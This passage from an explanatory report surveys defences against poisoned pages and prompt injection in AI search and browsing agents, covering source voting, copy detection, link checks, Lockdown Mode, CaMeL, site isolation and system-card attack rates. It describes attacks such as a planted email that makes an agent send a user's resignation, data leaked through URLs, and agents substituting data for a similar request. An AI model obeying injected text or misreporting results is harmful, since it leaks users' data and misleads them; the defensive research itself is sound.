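Larger groups reduce the loss. With three passages per group, one version's seven-point drop on the news questions disappeared. But ten passages then make only four groups, so two corrupted passages could spoil half of them. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

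### Giving higher-ranked pages more weight

RobustRAG treats a search engine's first result and its tenth alike. Shen and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because search companies have spent decades making the top positions hard to manipulate. Their method, ReliabilityRAG, also starts by getting a separate answer from each document. It drops documents that don't answer the question, and a second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Software finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, choosing higher-ranked documents to break ties. The main model answers from the full text of that set, so it loses less detail than it would with keywords.

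The next table gives GPT-4o-mini's results with ten documents. Each arrow runs from the score without an attack to the score with a false document in first place.

| Method | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77 → 45 | 66.6 → 58.6 | 81.0 → 75.2 |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 71 → 67 | 60.4 → 58.0 | 61.2 → 60.9 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 → 70 | 66.0 → 64.2 | 80.1 → 79.3 |

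RobustRAG's scores barely changed under attack. But even with the false document present, ordinary RAG scored slightly higher than RobustRAG on Natural Questions and much higher on biographies. On biographies, using RobustRAG lowered the score by 19.8 points without any attack, while the attack lowered ordinary RAG's score by only 5.8. ReliabilityRAG lowered scores by at most one point when there was no attack.

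Its guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's. The proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the contradiction checker's errors are limited and independent. Under these assumptions, the chance of selecting a bad document approaches zero as the number of documents grows, but this guarantees little for a list of ten. In simulations with plausible error rates, the method usually worked with up to about three bad documents in ten.

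For longer lists of documents, ReliabilityRAG draws small random samples that favour highly ranked documents, generates an answer from each sample and compares the answers. With 50 documents and the default settings, the top-ranked document has about a 10% chance of selection in each draw, and the last has about a 0.06% chance. In a test with Mistral-7B, a document containing an injection reached the final selection for 61.4% of questions when it ranked first, 12.3% when it ranked 25th and 0.8% when it ranked last.

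Favoring higher-ranked pages protects users only if attackers can't reach the top ranks. Shen and colleagues placed the bad document at each rank themselves, so they didn't test how hard it is for an attacker to get there. They also reordered Google's results with a model that scores relevance to the question. A false page written to answer that exact question is highly relevant, so it could rise to the ranks the method favors most.

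Fewer passages also give the correct answer than my table of ten suggests. Shen and colleagues found the correct answer word for word in only 19–31% of the documents that Google returned, depending on the question set. That is two or three in ten, which leaves little or no margin over two corrupted passages.

### Agents that search repeatedly

Both Xiang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues tested single questions with a fixed list of passages, but a bad page can also change what a browsing agent searches for next. Some tasks also require the agent to combine pages. In *DRNOISE*, no single record names the right supplier. A system that read each record separately would probably get "I don't know" from all of them, and the false trade review, as the only source giving an answer, would win the vote. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones, but they haven't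 tested this.

Zhu and colleagues tested two other defences on agents that write research reports. Agents seldom look for corroboration unprompted, as Shah and Ozgur found, so one defence told the agent to treat information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable evidence supported it. In the other, a second agent checked each claim in the finished report. The researchers tried both on DeerFlow, an open-source research system, with three models, and measured how often the report endorsed a planted false conclusion.

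| Defence | Reports endorsing the false conclusion, range across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before the research | 37–57% |
| Claim-by-claim check afterwards | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Each defence helped every model, but combining them did not always help more than using one alone. With Intern-S1-Pro, the combination gave 62%, compared with 57% for the instruction alone and 58% for the check alone. The checking agent searched the same mixture of true and false documents as the first agent, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation.

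### When agreement is evidence

All these methods treat agreement between sources as a sign of truth. Suppose a website publishes a certain claim with probability *p* if it is true and *q* if it is false. If *n* websites decide independently and all publish it, then

odds that the claim is true = earlier odds × (*p*/*q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.2 and even odds at the start, one website making the claim raises the probability that it is true to 80%, and three independent websites raise it to about 98%. If the second and third copied the first, the probability stays at 80%.

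Copying is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found near-copies at another outlet for 18.9% of them. This is a lower bound, because the sample left out most of the archive and the software missed reworded copies. Of 150 sampled matched pairs, 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 8 reproduced the same press release or statement. Most of the rest were false matches.

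If a search for antivirus programs returned five articles repeating a vendor's press release and three independent tests contradicting it, the press release would win a majority vote 5–3. If the system counted the five articles as one source, the press release would lose 3–1. RobustRAG's certificate covers only a limited number of corrupted passages, so a single false press release repeated in several articles could exceed the limit.

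Metales and colleagues also tested whether models detect copying. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by one report or by three identical ones. The table gives the share of claims that each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies from three outlets | Three copies from one outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 0% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 62% |
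| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% |

The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, were much more likely to accept a claim when the copies carried different outlet names. Someone who owns many websites, like the operators of the Pravda network, can easily supply those names. For the Gemini models, the increase from one report to three copies could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report, so removing copies could hardly protect it. Similarly, the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested endorsed the false conclusion, on average, in 54.7% of reports with one false document and 61.0% with three.

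Telling a model that its sources are copies can make it reject too much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one story, it rejected every false claim, but also the true ones.

A better remedy was to show the model only one report from each group of copies. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and used two programs to find copies, one comparing the wording and the other checking whether a later report added new names or figures. Filtering out copies cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies and 14% for reworded ones. When the rewording also added invented details, phi4 still accepted 34% of the false claims. Filtering also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2.

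These programs recognise copied text but can miss a shared source when the wording differs. Among 63 pairs of real articles that drew on the same source but were worded differently, the program that looked for new names and figures caught only 17%. Journalists who rewrite a press release usually add material of their own. The programs also miss websites that coordinate a lie without copying each other's text, a problem that *Copies Are Not Confirmations* leaves unsolved.

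Asking several AI agents instead of one doesn't make the evidence independent. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents read the same feed and then voted on a rumour. They accepted it more than half the time, and a judge with access to the original material did no better.

### A fact with one true source

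Some facts have only one genuine source. For example, a small company's release notes may be the only page that gives the year its program came out. That page gets one vote, and one poisoned page can match it. Voting can't guarantee the correct answer in such cases, because protecting against even one corrupted passage requires a lead of at least two votes.

Requiring two separate sources is worse, since it rejects true claims that have only one source even when nobody is attacking. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, where each lie had one original and ten copies, this rule accepted 80% of true claims when a fifth of them had only one source, but 22% when four-fifths did. It also accepted 43–46% of the lies, because any copy the software failed to recognize as a copy counted as a second source.

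A system can instead give the answer and say that it is based on one page. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) describes a claim checker that similarly reports, alongside its verdict, how far PubMed, Google and Wikipedia agree. Its models were most confident when all three agreed. But Google's results can include Wikipedia articles, so the three sources are not fully independent.

### Credibility scores and known publishers

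If counting sources is unreliable, a system can try to weigh them. A credibility score might depend on the type of site, links from other sites or, for research, citations. It shouldn't depend on how a page looks, because the attacker controls that. Zhu and colleagues presented false conclusions in several styles, and agents endorsed them in 61.0% of reports when the document resembled a research paper and 37.5% when it resembled a social media post. The gap between these two styles was wider than the gap between prestigious and obscure institutions.

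*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested hand-assigned scores for each type of source on a small collection of 120 health documents. The scores raised the share of relevant documents among the top five from 48% to 72%, but reduced the average rate at which the system retrieved adversarial documents only from 0.32 to 0.28.

A stricter approach is to read only known publishers. This would have excluded the invented hot-dog champion's personal website and the fake DeBank site. It can't exclude poisoned text on a site already on the list. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that filtering out new domains doesn't work against attackers who use existing pages. The approach would also let in press releases, because known publishers print them.

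The main objection is that such lists entrench large sites and exclude local knowledge. A new website can't earn a reputation if agents never read it, and established sites would collect even more of the citations that make them look credible. Agents would miss information that big publishers ignore, such as whether a village pharmacy has closed or whether last night's antivirus update disables a certain printer. Blocking user-generated pages has a similar drawback.

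Supporters of strict lists can reply that no answer is better than a scammer's answer, especially about medicine or money. Rousseau and colleagues scored their agent tests on a similar judgement. If every document came from a site that looked disreputable, an agent got full marks for declining to answer, just as it did for answering correctly, even though the documents were accurate. That is reasonable for a question about drug doses, but it gives no weight to losing accurate information from small sites. None of these studies measures how much useful information a list of approved publishers would exclude.

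Credibility can play a smaller part, as in ReliabilityRAG's version for short lists, which uses rank only to choose between equally large sets of consistent documents. A document from a small site therefore still counts, but even a correct one can be rejected if it contradicts a larger group of documents that agree. *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (Li, Padman and Krishnan, 2026) compares handbooks that medical institutions give to transplant patients and finds that they often disagree. These sources are all reputable, and nobody has poisoned them. A patient who asks about aftercare may need the instructions from their own hospital, even if every other handbook gives different ones.

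## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Voting between sources fails when enough of them are false, and filters miss some injections, so developers can also restrict the harm a misled agent can do. The expected loss from a page is the probability that it misleads the agent multiplied by the average loss when it does. Better training, ranking and voting reduce the probability, while restricting the agent's powers reduces the average loss.

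According to a summary by LLMBase, OpenAI assumes that agents will sometimes be deceived and tries to limit the consequences. A shop might similarly let a clerk refund small sums but refer large ones to a manager, because a persuasive swindler will sometimes fool a clerk. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble this kind of persuasion rather than blunt commands.

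Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can meet this standard reliably, so they recommend agents designed for narrower jobs.

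### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to the user's private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

If an agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send data out, an instruction injected into a web page can make it look up a private file and send the contents to the attacker. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the attack. A browsing agent can hardly avoid untrusted content, so its developers mostly restrict the other two. Even without email, an agent can leak data by loading an image or giving the user a link to click.

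Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this weakness, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors usually fixed it by blocking the route for sending data out, which left the model just as likely to follow the injected instruction. Willison distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

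These three capabilities matter for data theft. An agent without access to private data can still order the wrong product, so purchases and other actions need their own restrictions.

### OpenAI's link check

An injection might leak private information by making an agent request a web address that contains it. The user may not notice, because the request can happen in the background.

One possible defence is to let agents open only well-known sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why this isn't enough. Many respectable sites forward visitors to other addresses, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. OpenAI instead checks the exact address:

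1. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts explores the public web and records the addresses it finds.
2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, software looks for that address in the record.
3. If the address is there, the agent can open it.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user, who can decide whether to open the link.

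A web address that was already public, independently of any conversation, is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. When a link is unverified, the user sees a warning that it has not been verified and may include information from the conversation.

This check uses an index to protect data. It doesn't use the index to judge what a page says, and a page can pass simply because the crawler has found its address. An antivirus review with invented test scores would pass once the crawler had recorded its address. OpenAI states that the safeguard does not automatically guarantee that:

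- a page's content is trustworthy
- a site won't try to manipulate the user
- a page contains no misleading or harmful instructions
- browsing is safe in every other respect

According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, small leaks remain possible. The blogger, who reported the original problem to OpenAI in 2023, still considers the check a significant improvement. However, it protects users only in products whose developers apply it, and OpenAI's macOS and iOS apps once lacked an earlier version.

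### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode goes further by removing most of the ways to send data out. It limits browsing to saved pages, turns off Agent Mode, deep research and file downloads, and stops code written in ChatGPT's Canvas editor from using the network. OpenAI announced the mode for organisations in February 2026, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

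The software enforces these limits whatever the model outputs. An injection might cause the model to request a live page, but the model no longer has a tool that can fetch one.

Lockdown Mode leaves some routes open. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex or automatically disable every connected app in workspaces that an organisation manages. Administrators have to choose which apps to allow, and OpenAI advises them not to let ChatGPT make changes through an app if an attacker might see the result. Individual users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat.

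Injected instructions can still reach the model through saved pages and uploaded files. OpenAI says such an instruction could "cause an incorrect answer". It also says the mode substantially reduces the risk of data leaks, but doesn't guarantee that it prevents them.

Lockdown Mode disables Agent Mode altogether, which makes it unsuitable for anyone who wants a browsing agent. OpenAI considers Lockdown Mode unnecessary for most users. For people who keep the riskier features, OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* explains the warnings on them and acknowledges that the industry hasn't fully addressed the risks, "especially prompt injections".

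### Separating the planner from the reader

An agent can keep more of its powers if the model that chooses its actions never reads untrusted text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, works this way. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the price of an antivirus program on the vendor's page and email it to a colleague:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no web pages. It writes a short program that opens the page, extracts the price and emails it to the colleague.
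2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the page.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns the price.
4. The software stores the price without showing it to the planner, and records where it came from.
5. Before sending the email, the software checks it against any security rules, such as a limit on who may receive private data.

An instruction on the page to email somebody else has no effect, because the program contains no such step. But if the page lists the wrong price, the colleague still receives it.

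CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute, one of six design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The patterns differ in how much they let untrusted text influence the agent.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results; text in the user's request can still affect the choice |
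| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of actions before reading any results | The details of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted result, such as yes or no | The result for that document |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | The values that the second model extracts |
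| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program in advance | The values that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The search or command that the model has already derived from the prompt |

These restrictions can prevent an agent from finishing its work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in systems where a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents. On 112 industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks, giving every agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

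On a separate benchmark of injected instructions, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from older models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL. Across the two benchmarks, GPT-5.5 therefore completed fewer tasks with CaMeL and had no measured gain in security, although CaMeL might still stop stronger attacks that the injection benchmark doesn't include.

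The few attacks that got past CaMeL worked because one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, whose planner then treated the text as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues blocked all of these attacks by sending instructions and data through separate channels, but this lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

Most of the tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a result showed that the task needed an extra step, the program couldn't add one. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one, which the program then used. This resembles the lazy grounding that Zhang, Huang and colleagues found, where an agent answers a similar question instead of the one it was asked. Here the security design contributes to the error, because the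 planner never sees the result and can't notice the substitution.

*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than lighter defences based on prompts or filters, partly because it may have to rewrite a program that fails.

Operating a website is harder to plan in advance than sending an email, because the next click depends on what appears on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with many branches, such as one for handling a cookie notice. A typical program had 213 lines and 41 tool calls. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the system completed 28% of 109 tasks on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

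Injected instructions can't add actions to such a program, but a deceptive page can make the reading model misreport what is on the screen. The program may then follow a branch the planner wrote for a different situation and, for example, open an advertiser's site. Foerster and colleagues tried two extra checks, and attacks bypassed both.

Separation helps less against false data than against instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data and found that they succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's separation alone and 23.1% with its security rules as well.

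Some newer designs restrict what the reading model can return. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a method by Nikolić and colleagues that covers untrusted parts of a page with labelled placeholders. The agent can learn about those parts only through a separate model, which must answer with yes or no, a number, a date or one of several fixed options. A poisoned page can't pass the agent an instruction in the form of a date, but it can still pass along a false release date.

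### Keeping websites apart

Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which prevents one website from reading or changing another's content, so a malicious page in one tab can't read a bank statement open in another. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly treats each site as a separate zone of trust. An agent that can see and act on several sites may carry information between them.

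In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how seven browsers with AI agents handle this boundary (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). They built harmless test pages on two domains and asked each agent questions that it could answer only by reading particular parts of those pages. The table shows ChatGPT Atlas in its more powerful Agent Mode.

| Browser agent | Reads another site's content embedded in a page | Reads tabs from different sites together | Types text when the user asks |
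|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

Four of the agents could both read embedded content and type, so a successful injection could make them copy data from one site into a form on another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this with Atlas, which OpenAI has since shut down. Simple injections failed against the other three. For those three, the protection that the same-origin policy used to provide now depends on how well the model resists injections.

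The researchers couldn't always tell whether an agent lacked an ability or declined to use it, and a more sophisticated injection might have worked where theirs failed. They recorded an ability as present if it appeared even once, and as absent only after at least three failed attempts. Products have also changed since the tests. The University of Washington points out that the least risky browser, Firefox AI Mode, was also the most limited.

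Stronger isolation can protect an agent without making it much less useful. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes SOPGuard, which asks for approval when an agent is about to move data between sites. In the open-source browser BrowserOS, SOPGuard eliminated same-origin policy violations on the researchers' own benchmark and added about 2–6% to running time, with no significant loss in completed tasks.

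*SPIDES* (2026) argues against relying mainly on the boundary between sites as a defence. Many transfers between sites are harmless, such as copying a hotel's address into a map, and shouldn't need approval. But an agent can do damage within one site, for example by moving a user's private email address from a social network's account page to a public profile. Isolating sites from each other would not by itself prevent this, because the data never leaves the site.

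Information can also cross between sites through an agent's memory. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a user who visits a fake bank site that gives a false contact number. The agent might recognise the fraud at the time but later, relying only on its saved history, give the user that number as the bank's. The fake site wouldn't need to inject an instruction, because a false statement saved in the agent's memory would be enough. Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't test this scenario, but they found that Atlas, Gemini and Comet could combine saved information from different sites.

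### Asking the user first

Another safeguard is to have the user approve important actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this for every agent, as far as practical. Someone who asked for an email will probably be willing to read the draft before the agent sends it. Checking is harder through a voice assistant, or when the agent proposes a technical command that the user doesn't understand.

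People also get tired of checking. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which users often missed or ignored security warnings, and frequent permission requests made them less careful. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab describes a May 2026 paper by Wu, Yang and colleagues, who studied how people make permission decisions and trained a model to predict them. Such a model could reduce requests, but a wrong prediction might give an agent access that its user would have refused.

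Approval works best when the user can recognise the mistake. A user can see that an email is going to a stranger or that an order is for ten licences instead of one. But if the agent proposes buying one licence for a worthless antivirus program from the program's own website, everything on the confirmation screen may be correct. A user who asked the agent for advice because they didn't know which program to choose is unlikely to catch this error.

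### A false answer from a restricted agent

Suppose a developer applies nearly all of these restrictions to an agent that recommends antivirus programs. The agent cannot access the user's files or accounts, reads only saved pages and cannot buy anything. Its planner never receives the text of a web page. A user asks which program detects the most viruses, and the saved pages include several reviews that praise a worthless program and give invented test scores.

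The reading model extracts the scores accurately. The planner's code sorts them and puts the worthless program first, and the user receives a recommendation with correct citations. No private data has left the system, and the agent has followed its plan exactly. The agent cannot make purchases, but the user then visits the vendor's site and pays for the program.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a similar tool, which summarises product reviews from an online shop. In their safest design, a model reads each review separately and reduces it to fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use", and the system then combines the results. An instruction in one review can't affect how the model reads the others or make it disparage a rival product. A dishonest reviewer can still get a product into every favourable category, but could do the same with an ordinary glowing review.

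With this design, an injection can have no more effect than a fake review, so one review can no longer control the whole summary. But Bi and colleagues found that fake reviews alone were enough to make the shopping agents they tested recommend fictional brands. The harm from such a recommendation depends on what the user does next, which restrictions on the agent can't control.

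## Whether the weakness can be removed

Developers restrict what agents can do because poisoned pages sometimes mislead them. Most of these restrictions would be unnecessary if a model could resist every poisoned page. There is a serious argument that no model can resist all injected instructions, and a separate one that no agent can resist all false claims.

### The argument about instructions

1. A language model receives its instructions and its reading matter as one sequence of tokens.
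2. Training teaches the model which parts to obey, and no learned boundary is right for every possible text.
3. Attackers can keep changing their text until they find a version that the model gets wrong.
4. Therefore, nobody can fully prevent prompt injection inside the model.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a version of this argument in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C compared prompt injection with an older problem that programmers know how to fix. SQL is a language for sending commands to databases. In an SQL injection, someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the programmer's command separate from the user's text, so the database never treats that text as a command.

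A confused deputy is a program that has special powers and uses them on behalf of somebody who doesn't have them. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary one. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that it offers no place to make the same repair, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. In David C's view, training the model, marking untrusted text and scanning for injections are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks.

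OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own browser, Atlas, that month, writing in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the problem is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people. OpenAI had a commercial reason to sound more confident, which makes the admission more credible.

Neither statement is a proof. David C writes only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. The claim that instructions and the content a model reads share one channel describes current models, and researchers might one day build a model that keeps them apart. The claim that every learned boundary has errors is a well-supported generalisation from experience.

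Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that some successful injection exists, not how hard it is to find. An attack that took a million attempts to discover would be a greater concern for a bank than for someone looking for a hotel.

### Training and filtering

Training can make successful injections harder to find. OpenAI built an automated attacker, a language model that learned from its own successes and failures. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the browser agent would react, including the agent's private reasoning. The attacker can revise the injection several times before finalizing it. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the injections that worked.

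In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. A planted email in the inbox led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI gave all Atlas users a model trained against such attacks but didn't publish how often attacks succeeded before and after the change. It expects its computing power and its access to the agent's reasoning to keep it ahead of outside attackers, though an attacker needs only one injection that OpenAI hasn't found.

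Filters inspect text before the model acts on it. The crudest ones block known phrases, and David C warns against relying on them because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. Anthropic uses probes that scan tool output for anything resembling an injected instruction. Its auto mode adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. But the classifier is also a trained system, so it can make mistakes too.

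### Success rates in browser tests

Developers publish test results for new models in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) both include tests of injections written by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their flaws. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always saw the injection, so the results show how often attacks succeed once the agent has seen them. Each model faced ten attempts per scenario. The table covers runs in which the model could reason before acting, and the brackets show how many scenarios had at least one successful attack.

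| Model and test | Success rate without safeguards | Success rate with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, July | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Mythos 5, July | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0% |
| Opus 5, July | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% |
| Sonnet 5, July | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 0% |
| Fable 5, September | 6.04% (18 of 110) | 0.09% (1 of 110) |
| Fable 5.1, September | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% |
| Opus 5, September | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0% |
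| Sonnet 5, September | 0.28% (2 of 110) | 0% |

These are large gains. On the same July test, attacks succeeded about a ninth as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8, the model it replaced. But more capable models aren't always more resistant. Sonnet 5 did best in both tests without safeguards, although Fable 5.1 is more capable.

Another of Anthropic's safety measures accounts for most of Fable 5.1's failures. When a request seems to involve hacking or biological risks, a classifier can pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. That model took over in 11% of the attempts, and 20 of the 29 successful attacks were against it. Fable 5.1 handled about 920 attempts alone, and eight of them succeeded, or roughly 0.9%.

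The Decoder suggested in a headline that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, citing the 0% result. That result is for Opus 5 with auto mode; the model alone failed in 11 scenarios. Even with no successful attacks, up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence, if the 110 September scenarios were a random sample of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution about the company's alignment tests, noting that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

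Results from different tests don't form a trend. Anthropic had earlier reported an attack success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5, or 1.4% with improved safeguards, when an adaptive attacker made 100 attempts per environment. The later Opus 4.8 did far worse in July, possibly because the attacks were harder. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every prompt injection test, but in some circumstances it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

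OpenAI's published averages cover emails, files and code as well as web pages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August results for the three versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's July card includes the same three models in a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions to attack AI systems. That benchmark covers coding, tool use and operating a screen.

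| Model | OpenAI's test, average success rate | Gray Swan's benchmark, chance of success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The models rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Luna is the safest version by OpenAI's figures, and Sol is the safest by Gray Swan's.

In the September edition of Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 1.0% against Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best result for another company's model. The rate for Anthropic's Opus 5 rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added scenarios and attacks and the results began to include handovers to older models. Anthropic published these comparisons with its competitors. It tested Claude without its special defences against injection,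 while the other companies' public services may have had theirs switched on.

### From one attempt to a hundred

A low success rate per attempt can still give a persistent attacker a good chance. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

1 − (1 − 0.01)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For ten attempts this is about 10%, and for 100 it is about 63%.

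Attempts are rarely independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. If an agent always obeyed the injection in one scenario in a hundred and never in the rest, the average success rate would also be 1%. But an attacker facing a randomly chosen scenario would have a 1% chance of success no matter how many times they tried in it.

Fable 5.1's browser results lie between these extremes. If every attempt had carried the same independent 2.64% chance of success, about 26 of the 110 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only ten did. VentureBeat reported results for the older Opus 4.6 when it was operating a computer rather than browsing. Without safeguards, the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. If the attempts had been independent, success would have been almost certain after about 25. With safeguards, the attacker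 still succeeded 57.1% of the time with 200 attempts.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, so the formula may underestimate the danger.

The expected number of victims doesn't depend on whether the attacks succeed independently of one another. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the average success rate is 1%, the attacker can expect ten successes, whether they are spread evenly or confined to people with a particular setup.

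### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues found that published defences did much worse against attackers who adapted to them. Testing a defence on a fixed list of known attacks can therefore make it look stronger than it is. Anthropic cites the paper in both system cards and gives the same warning about fixed tests.

The results of Anthropic's coding tests depend a lot on which attacker is used. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 scenarios, then ran it on the same 40, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later built a stronger version by training for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded against models that could reason before acting, as reported in the September card.

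| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68 | 90.93 | 18.21 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70 | 86.87 | 34.09 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 56.87 | 12.80 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 19.47 | 15.76 |

The same model, Opus 5, looked highly resistant to one attacker and nearly defenceless against the other. The probes stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against it, but the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. The probes made only a small difference for Sonnet 5.

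All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through requests that had been passed to Opus 4.8, and none succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But Gray Swan trained the earlier attacker against older Claude models, and Anthropic does not say that the stronger one practised on Fable 5.1. An attacker that had practised on it might succeed.

Anthropic replies that these conditions are deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers don't usually know the exact setup they are targeting, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. David C similarly advises developers to log failed tool calls, since they may reveal an attacker who is still refining an injection. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a company's private agent but weaker for a consumer product, because an attacker can sign up for the product and see how it behaves.

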